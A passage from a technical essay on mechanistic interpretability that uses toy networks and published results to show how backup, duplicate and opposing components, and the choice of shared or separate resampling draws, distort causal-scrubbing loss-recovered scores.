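| Scrubbing "Only B, reading the input" | 2 | 2 |
| Scrubbing "P and B, without that connection" | 2 | 0 |

Redwood Research's argument holds for the network with the switch. P's resampled value is +1 or −1, never 0, so B stays off. The network then outputs another input's label, and the loss rises to 2. Resampling shows how much the intact network relies on P.

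But resampling then cannot reveal B, because B activates only when P's signal is missing, and no replacement in a scrubbed run removes that signal. Even the false hypothesis that B ignores P therefore scores 100%. An experimenter could find this kind of backup by comparing zero ablation of P, which leaves performance unchanged, with resampling, which eliminates it. The same comparison would miss a backup that corrects errors, because neither ablation would lower performance.

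A switch is at least plausible in a model trained with dropout. But McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both measured self-repair under resampling, which is evidence against a switch, because a backup that ignored wrong signals would not have responded.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because resampling a component's output can have much the same effect as removing it. Rushing and Nanda drew their replacements from unrelated text, and they note that the replaced head then has almost no direct effect on the correct token. Most of the signal was therefore gone in the direction relevant to their measurements. In the two-component network, by contrast, a resampled P is either right or exactly wrong. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from other factual prompts, which probably supplied a wrong answer more often, but they did not control how wrong it was.

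Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative reason to expect backups that correct errors. Under their "iterative inference" hypothesis, the residual stream holds a first guess at the output, and many components act to reduce its remaining error. Such a component does nothing if earlier ones have already removed the error and reduces it if they have not, which is how B behaves. In support, they describe a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution shrinks as they add more of its own output to its input. They also mention evidence against the idea, such as heads that only look up the previous token and don't seem to undergo self-repair.

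### Responses in proportion to the disturbance

One can tell a switch from a correction by changing the primary's signal gradually. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four language models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict.

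The researchers set the core's activation to different points on the line between its values for the two statements. They call the position on this line the dose, λ. At λ = +1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between and favours neither verdict. At each dose they replaced the activation of one later neuron, or of a similarly small unit, with its activation on the partner statement. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict is that unit's contribution. It follows a straight line:

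contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens or reverses, and the researchers call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the unit passes on the core's signal and is a relay. Of the 81 units that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

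One neuron in Mistral, for instance, has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. With a neutral core it contributes −0.39, and with a fully reversed core it contributes about zero. The neuron's opposition fades in proportion to the core's signal, and nothing switches on during this change.

The backup B fits the same equation. At dose λ the primary outputs λ*s*, so B outputs *s* − λ*s* = (1 − λ)*s*. If output that supports the right answer counts as positive, B's contribution is 1 − λ, so own = 1 and γ = −1. B contributes nothing at λ = +1, supplies the answer at λ = 0 and supplies twice the answer at λ = −1. The switch's contribution would jump to 1 at λ = 0 and be 0 at the other two doses. Ahmad and colleagues found no such jump. After fitting the lines at the three main doses, they repeated the experiment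 at λ = ½ and λ = −½, where the lines' typical error was about 9% of a unit's range.

The equation also explains the penalty for an incomplete hypothesis. Resampling the core from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1 with equal probability, so λ averages 0. If a hypothesis includes a counterweight but omits its connection from the core, the unit's average contribution changes from own + γ to own. For B, it changes from 0 to 1, which adds the extra copy of the answer in the last hypothesis. A counterweight with a steeper slope would disturb the output more.

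Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used two of the three name movers as the core and swapped the names in the sentence to reverse the core's signal. Ten other heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of the ten follow the equation, and all seven are counterweights: five backup name movers, the third name mover and one negative name mover. The negative name mover has by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, almost three times the five backups' slopes combined. This suggests that much of the compensation on the task comes from weaker opposition. Gong and colleagues' figures for the other heads also suggested this.

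These results make a linear backup a reasonable model, but they don't show that backups are linear in general. The main experiment covers a single task, and the units came from a pool selected because their effect on the vocabulary was easy to read. The two extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so they are stronger evidence that the response is smooth than that it is linear, and a slightly curved line predicted them better than a straight one. The responses level off beyond a full reversal, and the equation fails there. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their work doesn't rule out a component that is uncoupled from the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

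Their counterweights also differ from B in how they behave in the intact network, where B is idle only because its two terms cancel exactly. Most of the strong counterweights oppose the right verdict in the intact model, so they are closer to opposing components than to dormant backups. Some units in Llama are nearly idle, but their effects are tiny, with terms of around 0.002. These results directly support linear compensation, but a strong component that is completely inactive until something goes wrong remains an idealisation.

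### Compensation through the final normalisation

Even when no backup component can respond, a scrubbed transformer can still compensate through the rescaling in its last LayerNorm. A hypothesis can leave out any head or MLP layer, but every component's direct path to the logits passes through this LayerNorm. The algorithm recomputes the scaling factor from the mixture of original and replaced activations unless the experimenter prevents it.

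Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation usually shrinks this factor because the components' outputs on a given input tend to point in similar directions. A replacement output from an unrelated input is less likely to point the same way as the others, so adding it to them gives a residual stream with a smaller norm.

Suppose, for example, that the important and the unimportant components each contribute a vector of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 on the same input. Their sum has length √(1 + 1 + 0.4) ≈ 1.55. If the replacement for the unimportant part is unrelated to the important part, the similarity falls to 0 and the length to √2 ≈ 1.41. The model then divides by a number about 9% smaller, so everything the important components add to the logits grows by about 10%. If they favour the right answer, this offsets some of what the replacements removed, and the hypothesis scores higher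 than it would with a fixed factor.

Rescaling can more than make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where an ablation could not affect any later head or MLP layer. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token.

Estimates of the size of this effect seem to conflict. Rushing and Nanda put it at roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in their counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that rescaling cannot explain why many of their counterweights went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, because it can change the size of a contribution but not its sign.

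However, the first percentage is a share of what the ablated head used to contribute, while the second is a share of the change in a later unit. The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, which tends to shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which adds a new signal of similar strength and need not shorten the stream. In several of their measurements the stream grew, so rescaling worked against compensation. They checked three neurons in three models. The 4.5% comes from a dose far beyond a full reversal, and at a full reversal the figure was at most 0.6%. They say the check does not carry over to ablations that delete a signal.

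A scrubbed run may resemble either experiment, depending on the dataset. Replacements drawn from a narrow set of matched sentences will often carry the opposite answer, while those drawn from general text will mostly be unrelated. But a scrubbed run can replace hundreds of outputs at once, which neither study did, so the figure for a scrubbed run could exceed 4.5%.

Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to freeze the normalisation while they ablate. Causal scrubbing can do something similar, because Redwood Research allows any rewriting of the model's graph that leaves its results unchanged. An experimenter can make the normalisation factor a separate node, computed directly from the input, and mark it in the hypothesis as important and as representing the whole input. If no two inputs are identical, the factor then keeps its value from an ordinary run on the reference input, even when other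 activations change. The drawback is that the scrubbed run receives one number from the intact model that the hypothesis does not explain.

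## Duplicate components and the choice of shared or separate draws

A hypothesis can leave out a backup and still score 100%, because the backup contributes nothing while its primary works. Leaving out a duplicate does change the score, since a duplicate is always active. The size of the change can depend on whether the omitted components take their replacement values from the same random input or from different ones, which most informal explanations don't specify. A second hypothetical network illustrates both points.

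### Two copies of the same answer

The task is the same as in the backup network: to output a label *s* that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two components, A and B, each copy the input. The network adds them and clips the sum to the range from −1 to 1:

A = *s*,  B = *s*,  output = A + B, clipped to [−1, 1]

The sum is 2*s*, which clipping reduces to *s*. The squared-error loss is 0 in the intact network and 2 with shuffled labels.

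Either copy is sufficient, so if an experimenter sets B to zero, the sum is *s* and the loss stays at 0. Mean ablation gives the same result because B averages zero. Resampling B raises the loss because half the time the random input has the opposite label, and then the copies cancel, the output is 0 and the loss is 1.

The table puts all the results on the loss-recovered scale, with *s*′ as the label of a random input.

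| Test | Output | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation of B | *s* | 0 | 100% |
| Scrubbing "Both matter" | *s* | 0 | 100% |
| Scrubbing "A matters, B does not" | *s* or 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Scrubbing "Neither matters", shared draw | *s*′ | 2 | 0% |
| Scrubbing "Neither matters", separate draws | 1, 0 or −1, unrelated to *s* | 1.5 | 25% |

The hypothesis "A matters, B does not" should lose some of its score, because B's output carries the answer in the intact network, which makes B relevant in Redwood Research's sense. But the missing 25 points measure the harm done by a copy that gives a conflicting answer, so they don't show that the network would do worse without B.

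Causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish a perfect duplicate from a perfect backup, which no combination of removals can do. Leaving out the duplicate lowers the score by 25 points, while leaving out the backup does not lower it at all. This is because the replacement values come from undisturbed runs, in which the duplicate is active and the backup is not.

However, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish this network from one that averages A and B. When each value is +1 or −1, the average equals the clipped sum. Scrubbed runs use only values that the components produce on real inputs, so the two networks behave identically in every scrubbed run. They differ only when a copy is missing. Zero-ablating B halves the averaging network's output, giving a loss of 0.25, but does not affect the clipped network's output. An experimenter therefore has to remove a copy to find out whether one is enough.

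The last two rows of the table test the same claim, that neither component matters, but their scores differ. With a shared draw, both copies carry the label of the same random input, so the output is exactly right or exactly wrong. With separate draws, the copies disagree half the time, and the output is then 0. In both cases the output is unrelated to the correct answer. Separate draws score better only because they produce fewer confident outputs, and squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily. A network that always output 0 would score 50%.

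### One random input or several

Redwood Research acknowledges this ambiguity and illustrates it with four unimportant activations, two feeding one important node and two feeding another. An experimenter could take all four from one random input, use a separate input for each receiving node, or use a separate input for each activation. The researchers consider all three reasonable and say that they test subtly different hypotheses. Separate draws allow more combinations of activations, so they test a more specific hypothesis, which adds the claim that the relations among the unimportant activations make no difference.

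By default, Redwood Research uses one draw for each receiving node. They could have gone further and given every activation its own draw, but they give two reasons against this.

One is that the result would depend on how the experimenter draws the graph. An attention layer, for example, can be a single node or one node for each head. The problem arises even without any redundancy. Take a network with a single component that outputs *s*, and rewrite it as the sum of *k* equal parts, each *s*/*k*. The network computes exactly what it did before. If each part has its own draw, however, the hypothesis that nothing matters has an average loss of 1 + 1/*k* and a score of

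(1 − 1/*k*)/2

That is 0% for the undivided component, 25% for two parts and about 46% for twelve. As the number of parts grows, their sum gets closer to its average of zero. Separate draws then amount to mean ablation, which Redwood Research wanted to avoid.

Their other reason is that they don't believe every correlation is irrelevant. They want the activations to stay "somewhat reasonable" and keep some of the relations they have on ordinary inputs, although they aren't sure which relations matter. If every activation had its own draw, an experimenter would immediately have to add claims about which activations belong together, just to keep the loss from becoming very high.

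Redwood Research also allows hypotheses that require a single draw for the whole model, but prefers to start with separate draws, which test more and sometimes make it easier to work out which correlations remain. The researchers also imagine a debate in which either side can ask for terms to share a draw, which makes sense only if the terms start out separate.

The default still lets the experimenter choose between shared and separate draws. In the duplicate network, A and B both feed the output, so they share a draw if the hypothesis omits them, and "Neither matters" scores 0%. But Redwood Research also describes a way to include unimportant components explicitly, by assigning them a feature that has the same value on every input, so that any input qualifies as a replacement. If A and B each have such a node, they have separate draws, and the score is 25%. An experimenter who reports a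 score for a hypothesis with several omitted components therefore needs to say how the draws were made.

### What happens to compensation among omitted parts

Sharing a draw lowers the score of a false hypothesis in the duplicate network, but it can raise such a score from 0% to 100% in the backup network.

There, P = *s* and B = *s* − P, and the hypothesis "Only B, reading the input" scores 0% because P's connections to the output and to B have separate draws. If all unimportant activations share one input, both connections carry *s*′:

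output = *s*′ + (*s* − *s*′) = *s*

B cancels exactly the wrong signal that P sends to the output, so the loss is 0 and the score is 100%.

This scrubbed run is the same experiment as resampling P alone and letting B respond. It correctly shows that the network can tolerate a wrong signal from P. But the hypothesis is that B carries the behaviour in the intact network, which is false because B outputs zero there. Path patching would also accept this false hypothesis, because it uses one input for all the unimportant paths.

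The general rule is that shared draws preserve compensation among the omitted parts, while separate draws break it. For squared error, a short calculation makes this precise. Suppose that the output is the sum of an included part, *I*, and two omitted contributions, *u*₁ and *u*₂, which each average zero. Once the omitted contributions come from random inputs, they have no relation to the label or to *I*. With a shared draw, the average loss is

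average of (*I* − *s*)² + Var(*u*₁) + Var(*u*₂) + 2 Cov(*u*₁, *u*₂)

Here Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the contributions tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to offset each other. Separate draws make the contributions independent, so the covariance term is zero.

The table applies the formula to both networks. Clipping and averaging give the same outputs in scrubbed runs, so each duplicate's contribution counts as *s*/2.

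| | Duplicates: "Neither matters" | Backup: "Only B, reading the input" |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted contributions | *s*/2 and *s*/2 | *s* directly, −*s* through B |
| Loss from the included part | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two variances | 0.5 | 2 |
| Covariance term | +0.5 | −2 |
| Loss with a shared draw | 2 | 0 |
| Loss with separate draws | 1.5 | 2 |
| Score, shared draw | 0% | 100% |
| Score, separate draws | 25% | 0% |

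Neither shared nor separate draws are always the stricter test. Redwood Research warns that drawing correlated terms independently reduces the variance of their sum, which can make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is. This is true when the terms reinforce each other, as duplicates do. When they offset each other, independent draws increase the variance and make the hypothesis look worse.

If an experimenter runs the test with both shared and separate draws, the difference between the two losses in this simple setting is twice the covariance, so its sign shows whether the omitted parts reinforce or offset each other. This comparison won't detect a dormant backup, because "Only P" omits a component that always outputs zero in undisturbed runs, and it scores 100% however the inputs are drawn.

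The score also depends on the number of copies. If the clipped network has three duplicates and the hypothesis includes only one, a shared draw gives the other two the same label, which then determines the output. That label is wrong half the time, so the average loss is 2 and the score is 0%. With separate draws, both omitted copies have the wrong label only a quarter of the time, and the score is 50%. Yet zero-ablating both of them would leave the behaviour intact.

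### Merging a pair or giving each component its own node

The same choice arises for redundant components that a hypothesis includes. When several components compute one feature, Redwood Research offers two ways to represent them. The experimenter can merge the components into a single node of the model's graph, so that they take their values from the same input, or repeat the feature in the interpretation and give each component its own node. With separate nodes, each component takes its values from its own input, which must match the reference input on that feature.

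In the duplicate network, both versions score 100% because A and B carry only *s*. Real components usually carry other information too. Suppose we add an unrelated value, *n*, to the averaging version of the network, where *n* is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. The hypothesis claims only that A and B represent *s*.

| What the components output | Original loss | Merged node | Separate nodes |
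|---|---|---|---|
| A = *s* + *n*, B = *s* − *n* | 0 | Loss 0, score 100% | Loss 0.5, score 75% |
| A = *s* + *n*, B = *s* + *n* | 1 | Loss 1, score 100% | Loss 0.5, score 125% |

In the top row, each component makes an error that the other corrects. A merged node keeps the two errors together, so they still cancel. Separate nodes draw *n* twice, so the errors no longer match. The separate-node hypothesis loses 25 points because it treats A and B as independent sources of the label, although each depends on the other to remove its error.

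A merged node tests only whether the pair together supplies the label, not what each component contributes. The primary and backup from the other network would pass as a merged pair, and so would a working component merged with one that does nothing. Merging is sensible if the explanation makes no claim about the individual components, but a high score is then no evidence that they are duplicates.

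Using separate nodes is a stronger hypothesis, but it doesn't always lower the score when it is false. In the bottom row, both components have the same error, and drawing it twice lets the two versions partly cancel. The scrubbed network does better than the original even though the hypothesis that the errors are unrelated is false.

Neither version tests whether one copy would be enough, because both always supply A and B with the correct label, so the network never runs with only one of them.

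### Interference between features

Errors like *n* are common in networks that represent more features than they have neurons, because the features then interfere with each other. A neuron that squares the sum of two features, for instance, outputs

(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂

The first two terms each depend on one feature, while the last is interference.

Redwood Research handles such cases by rewriting the model as a set of terms that each represent one feature, plus an error term. The hypothesis explains the feature terms and marks the error as unimportant. In a scrubbed run, the error comes from another input, so it falls on different examples than usual. Its average effect on the loss stays roughly the same, so the scrubbed model has about the same loss as the original. Redwood Research considers this the right result because the model does tolerate a random error, and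 the hypothesis includes no further claim about that error.

This works only if the error is unstructured, which is why the researchers want an explanation to describe any active compensation for it. Suppose a network outputs the correct label plus an error *e* with mean 0 and variance 0.4, and another component subtracts *e*/2. The remaining error is *e*/2, so the original loss is 0.1. If a hypothesis omits both the error and the correction, and the two are drawn separately, the correction applies to the wrong error. The loss rises to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, for a score of 80%.

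With a shared draw, however, the correction still fits the error, and the hypothesis scores 100% without mentioning either. This happens by default whenever both feed the same node. The test therefore requires a hypothesis to describe compensation only when the error and its correction reach different nodes, when the hypothesis includes just one of them, or when the experimenter gives them separate draws.

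The researchers also point out that an experimenter can understate interference by writing a noise term as two halves and drawing each half separately, which halves the variance of the sum. For the same error without the correction, the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the network has not changed. The hypothesis could then omit a useful component, adding 0.2 to the loss, and its total would match the original exactly. The omitted duplicates gained their 25% in the same way, because they become noise once their labels come from random inputs, and separate draws reduce the variance of that noise.

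### Redundant heads in the parenthesis checker

Redwood Research's parenthesis checker, a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each, contains a similar pair. According to the researchers, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (layers and heads are numbered from zero) both check the first parenthesis and whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. Head 2.1 checks the nesting.

Chan and colleagues gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 separate nodes and separate inputs. Both inputs had to match the reference input on the result of the check, so the heads never received conflicting answers, although the sequences could differ in other ways. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss when the claimed feature was only that the numbers of open and close parentheses were equal, and 93% when the condition on the first parenthesis was added.

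The high score supports the claim that both heads carry the result of this check and that little else about their relation matters. It doesn't show whether the model needs both, because none of the reported hypotheses leaves out just one head. The score would fit either a clipped pair or an averaging one.

Claims about where the heads get their information lowered the score from 93% to 88% for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 84% for head 2.1 and 72% for all three. The losses were roughly additive, at 0.53 and 0.68 for the two partial hypotheses and 1.22 for the combined one. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, and the combined hypothesis's loss is more than twice the roughly 0.57 that a model would get by giving every sequence that same probability of being balanced.

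One control experiment tested the redundant pair, heads 1.0 and 2.0. According to the hypothesis, both depend on head 0.0, which measures the proportion of opening parentheses. When the researchers gave them head 0.0's output on a random input instead, the score fell by only four more points. That is more than chance would explain, but small for information that both heads supposedly need. Separate draws may have reduced the drop. The two heads are different receiving nodes, so by default each has its own random input, and one may get misleading information when the other does not. Most sequences are also unbalanced, so a random one often leads to the right answer anyway.

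The choice of draws had a clearer effect on head 2.1. This head reads the residual stream at every position and signals that the sequence is unbalanced if there is a violation anywhere. An early version of the hypothesis drew a separate input for each position, which had to match the reference only on whether there was a violation at that position. A scrubbed run could therefore combine up to 40 independent inputs, and one sign of imbalance was enough to change the answer. The score was 77%, and the scrubbed model was strongly biased towards "unbalanced".

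The researchers then split the residual stream at each position into the outputs of its components. In the table, the "relevant outputs" are those of the first attention layer and the first two MLP layers. The rest are the token embeddings and the output of the second attention layer. The losses come from Chan and colleagues.

| Draws at each position | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One matching input for the whole stream | 0.97 | 77% |
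| One matching input for all relevant outputs, a random input for the rest | 0.81 | 81% |
| A matching input for each relevant output, a random input for the rest | 0.69 | 84% |

Each row allows more replacements than the one above, yet the score rises. The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.06, so the overall improvement is well beyond chance, though the individual steps are less certain. The researchers' explanation is that some inputs contain signs of imbalance that the claimed feature misses. If the whole stream comes from one such input, head 2.1 receives these signs together and reacts to them. Mixing several inputs dilutes the signs.

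The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because a hypothesis that permits separate draws for these outputs must also permit a shared one, which would bring the score back to 77%. They also found that the loss increased when they took the output of the second attention layer, which the hypothesis treats as unimportant, from one input at all positions instead of from a different input at each. In the other experiments, the way they sampled unimportant activations made little difference.

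The researchers obtained the 84% for the claims about where head 2.1 gets its information by correcting the feature itself, not by this splitting. They had first assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the current position and those after it, but its attention pattern shows that it also gives some weight to earlier positions. Allowing for this raised the score from 77% to 84%, the same gain as splitting the stream. From the scores alone, the researchers could not have distinguished this correction from the splitting, which diluted the evidence against the hypothesis.

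## How compensation distorts the loss-recovered score

When a hypothesis leaves out a component that works against the behaviour, the scrubbed model often improves, because a random replacement opposes the right answer only some of the time. The score can then exceed 100%, or stay at 100% even though the hypothesis also omits something the network needs. A third hypothetical network shows both effects.

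### Two supporting components and one opposing component

The network simplifies an example from the discussion below Redwood Research's appendix, a model that computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*). Three components each copy a label *s*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network subtracts the third copy from the other two:

*a* = *s*,  *b* = *s*,  *c* = *s*,  *Y* = *a* + *b* − *c*

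Components *a* and *b* support the right answer, and *c* opposes it. The output *Y* is a logit, so its sign is the network's answer and its size is the network's confidence. The loss is the standard one for predicted probabilities:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−*sY*))

The product *sY* is the margin in favour of the right answer. The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.313 at 1, 0.693 at 0, 1.313 at −1 and 3.049 at −3.

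In the intact network the margin is always 1, so the network gives the right answer a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.313. With shuffled labels the margin is −1 half the time, so the average loss is 0.813. The loss-recovered score therefore rises from 0% to 100% as the loss falls by 0.5, from 0.813 to 0.313.

| Components in the hypothesis | Output | Possible margins | Average loss | Loss recovered |
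|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | *s* | 1 | 0.313 | 100% |
| *a* and *b* | 2*s* − *s*′ | 3 or 1 | 0.181 | 126% |
| *a* and *c* | *s*′ | 1 or −1 | 0.813 | 0% |
| Only *a*, shared draw | *s* + *s*′ − *s*′ = *s* | 1 | 0.313 | 100% |
| Only *a*, separate draws | *s* + *s*′ − *s*″ | 3, 1 or −1 | 0.497 | 63% |

The complete hypothesis scores 100%, but leaving out *c* raises the score to 126%. Half the time, the random input has the opposite label, so *c* supports the right answer instead of opposing it. The margin rises to 3 in those runs and stays at 1 in the others.

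A hypothesis with *a* and *c* also contains two of the three components, but it scores 0%. The two always cancel, so the output depends entirely on *b*, which carries a random label.

If we delete *c* from that hypothesis, the score rises from 0% to 100% under the default procedure. Both omitted components feed the output, so they share a draw and cancel each other whatever label they carry. With separate draws, they disagree half the time. When they disagree, the margin is equally likely to rise to 3 or fall to −1, but the fall produces a wrong answer and adds 1.0 to the loss, while the rise reduces the loss by only 0.26. The score is therefore 63%.

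"Only *a*" is a misleading shorthand, even though *b* and *c* cancel on every input. *a* and *b* are interchangeable, so "Only *b*" also scores 100%. "Only *a*" also implies that *b* can be deleted without harm, but setting *b* to zero makes the output zero on every input, which leaves the network with no answer.

Several conflicting hypotheses therefore receive the same score. *ScrubID*, a tool presented on its developer's personal website, tries to measure this kind of ambiguity. It collects circuits whose faithfulness is close to the best found and reports how much they disagree, including about which components are necessary. Its tests include synthetic networks with planted redundancy.

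### Opposing components and the choice of dataset

Redwood Research uses the IOI task as an example of the same problem. A model may rely on a heuristic that isn't always valid and use other components, such as the negative name movers, to counteract it. On inputs where the heuristic is valid, these components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that omits their effect will overstate how much the heuristic contributes, and a researcher may conclude that the explanation is complete and stop looking for other components that help.

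In the worked model, the 26 points gained by omitting *c* can hide a substantial error. Suppose a hypothesis includes *a* and *b*, but the feature it assigns to *a* is only loosely related to the label, so the replacements give *a* the wrong sign in 21% of runs. The average loss is 0.813 in those runs and 0.181 in the rest. The overall average is 0.313, which gives a score of exactly 100%.

Whether *c* counts as harmful depends on the dataset. Suppose *s* is a heuristic's guess, and in ordinary text it matches the true answer only 73% of the time. A margin of 1 in favour of *s* is then ideal, because it corresponds to a probability of 73%. Without *c* the margin would be 2 and the network would be overconfident. Scrubbing the same hypotheses on this broader dataset gives different results:

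| Components in the hypothesis | Score where *s* is always right | Score where *s* is right 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 100% | 100% |
| *a* and *b* | 126% | 41% |
| *a* and *c* | 0% | 0% |
| Only *a*, shared draw | 100% | 100% |

The broader dataset exposes the omission of *c*, because the scrubbed network's extra confidence now increases its loss whenever the heuristic is wrong. This fits Wang and colleagues' speculation that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. The IOI sentences resemble the first column, since the name that occurs once is always the right answer. A broader dataset doesn't help with "Only *a*", because *b* and *c* still cancel.

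This kind of opposition is familiar enough that some methods have a category for it. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), for example, learns an adjustable gate for each attention head and classifies the heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant based on their effect on task performance.

### Confident models and the shuffled-label baseline

The shape of the loss causes two further distortions, even without an opposing component. The loss is nearly flat at high margins, so a model can lose much of its margin with little increase in loss. At negative margins, the loss rises by about 1 for each unit the margin falls, so the shuffled-label loss grows with the model's confidence.

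For a network with a constant margin *M*, the loss on a wrong answer exceeds the loss on a right one by exactly *M*. The shuffled-label loss is therefore *M*/2 above the original loss. A network that always output zero would have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and a score of

1 − 2(0.693 − original loss) / *M*

The table compares this score with the results of omitting one copy from a network that simply adds two or three equal copies of the answer.

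| Original margin | Probability of the right answer | Score of a constant zero output | One of two duplicates omitted | One of three duplicates omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 24% | 62% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 43% | 72% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 86% | 93% | 99.6% |

The last column describes the same omission at every confidence level. Replacing one of three equal copies always lowers the average margin by a third. This lowers the score by 23 points in a network with low confidence, but by less than half a point in a very confident one. A researcher could easily dismiss the smaller drop as sampling error and conclude that the third copy does nothing. Unlike in the clipped duplicate network, where the output saturates before the loss is computed, the components here add normally and the loss itself saturates, so the effect of replacing the copy is still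 visible in the logits.

The constant output contains no information about the input, yet it scores 24% in the least confident network and 86% in the most confident. A positive score therefore doesn't show that the scrubbed model has any information about the answer. A scrubbed model can come close to a constant output when the hypothesis leaves out many parts and each is resampled independently.

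Measuring how much of what the model learned survives also requires the loss an uninformed guess would have. This can be calculated from the label frequencies without extra runs.

### Cancellation across inputs

A false hypothesis can also score well because replacements lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a study of the method on small constructed graphs whose workings are known, gives an example. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is either +1 or −1. The model computes the correct sum but then adds 2, so its average absolute error is 2. The hypothesis falsely claims that the last number is irrelevant.

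Half the time, resampling the last number leaves it unchanged, and the error is 2. A quarter of the time, it changes +1 to −1, which happens to correct the model's mistake, and the error is 0. In the remaining quarter, it changes −1 to +1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

The researchers recommend examining the loss on individual examples, which they say Redwood Research had begun to do. They also observe that such cancellation is more likely when the original model performs poorly, because replacements then have more room to improve it. Their other example is an extreme case in which the model does no better than random labels, so the original and shuffled-label losses are equal. They report 100% of the loss recovered, but the formula then divides zero by zero, so the score is undefined.

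Measuring the loss separately for each input doesn't always reveal compensation. In the worked model, the hypothesis that omits *c* gives *a* the wrong sign in 21% of runs. If those errors are equally common for both labels, the average loss on each input is 0.313, the same as in the intact network. The loss rises in some runs and falls in others on the same input, so averaging over runs hides the changes. A commenter on the study suggested averaging the absolute difference between the scrubbed and original losses. Taking that difference for each run before averaging would expose the error, because the increases and decreases could no longer cancel.

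Redwood Research constructed another example, in which a false hypothesis improves the model by giving it information it lacks. The task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which is effectively a coin toss for a model that can't compute the hash. Half the inputs are marked EASY, where a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. The other half are marked HARD, where a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing. The model guesses on EASY inputs and answers "I don't know" on HARD ones, for an average reward of 0.25.

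The hypothesis claims that the model outputs its guess on EASY inputs and the correct answer on HARD ones. Only the second claim is false. To scrub a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, the algorithm picks any input for which the hypothesis predicts 1. Half of these are other HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The rest are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1, which is the correct answer for the original input. The scrubbed model therefore earns 10 points on half the HARD inputs and never guesses wrong on any HARD input.

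On EASY inputs, half the replacements turn a guess into "I don't know", so the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. On HARD inputs, it rises from 0 to 5. The overall average rises from the original model's 0.25 to 2.625. The algorithm used the correct answer to choose the replacements, so the answer reached the output through them. No component compensates for another here, so looking for backups or opposing heads would not reveal the problem.

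### Comparing outputs instead of losses

In the discussion below the appendix, one reader argued that researchers should compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's. Suppose a model has learned to compute sin(*x*), and an experimenter scrubs it on data whose labels are all zero. A scrubbed model that computed cos(*x*) could have the same average squared error and score 100%. The reader proposed favouring hypotheses that give both a low loss and outputs close to the original model's.

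One of the developers replied that the experimenter can choose what to explain. An experimenter explaining why the model computes sin(*x*) should measure its distance from sin(*x*), while one explaining its poor performance on these labels should use the loss, which is just as high for cos(*x*). The reader objected that in practice nobody knows in advance which function a network computes, whereas its original outputs are always available.

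The answer to this used the example of a sum of three sines, where a hypothesis that finds only one term would reproduce the outputs perfectly while missing the other two. According to that answer, requiring close outputs would reduce false passes but would not guarantee that a hypothesis includes everything that matters.

We can test both sides on the worked model. The table shows four measures, each scaled so that 100% is the original model's value and 0% is the value for shuffled outputs. Output distance is the average squared difference between the scrubbed and original outputs. KL divergence, which commenters also proposed, measures how far the scrubbed model's predicted probabilities are from the original's.

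| Components in the hypothesis | Loss recovered | Average margin | Output distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *a* and *b* | 126% | 200% | 0% | 41% |
| *a* and *c* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only *a*, shared draw | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only *a*, separate draws | 63% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| None (constant zero output) | 24% | 0% | 50% | 52% |

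Both output comparisons reject the hypothesis that omits *c*. But when *b* and *c* share a draw, no comparison of outputs can detect what "Only *a*" leaves out, because the scrubbed output equals the original in every run.

Switching from loss to outputs doesn't remove the problem of the baseline. Output distance gives the same 0% to the hypothesis without *c*, which produces the right answer in every run, and to the hypothesis without *b*, which is right half the time. It also scores the constant output above both. KL divergence ranks the two hypotheses more sensibly but still scores the constant output above them.

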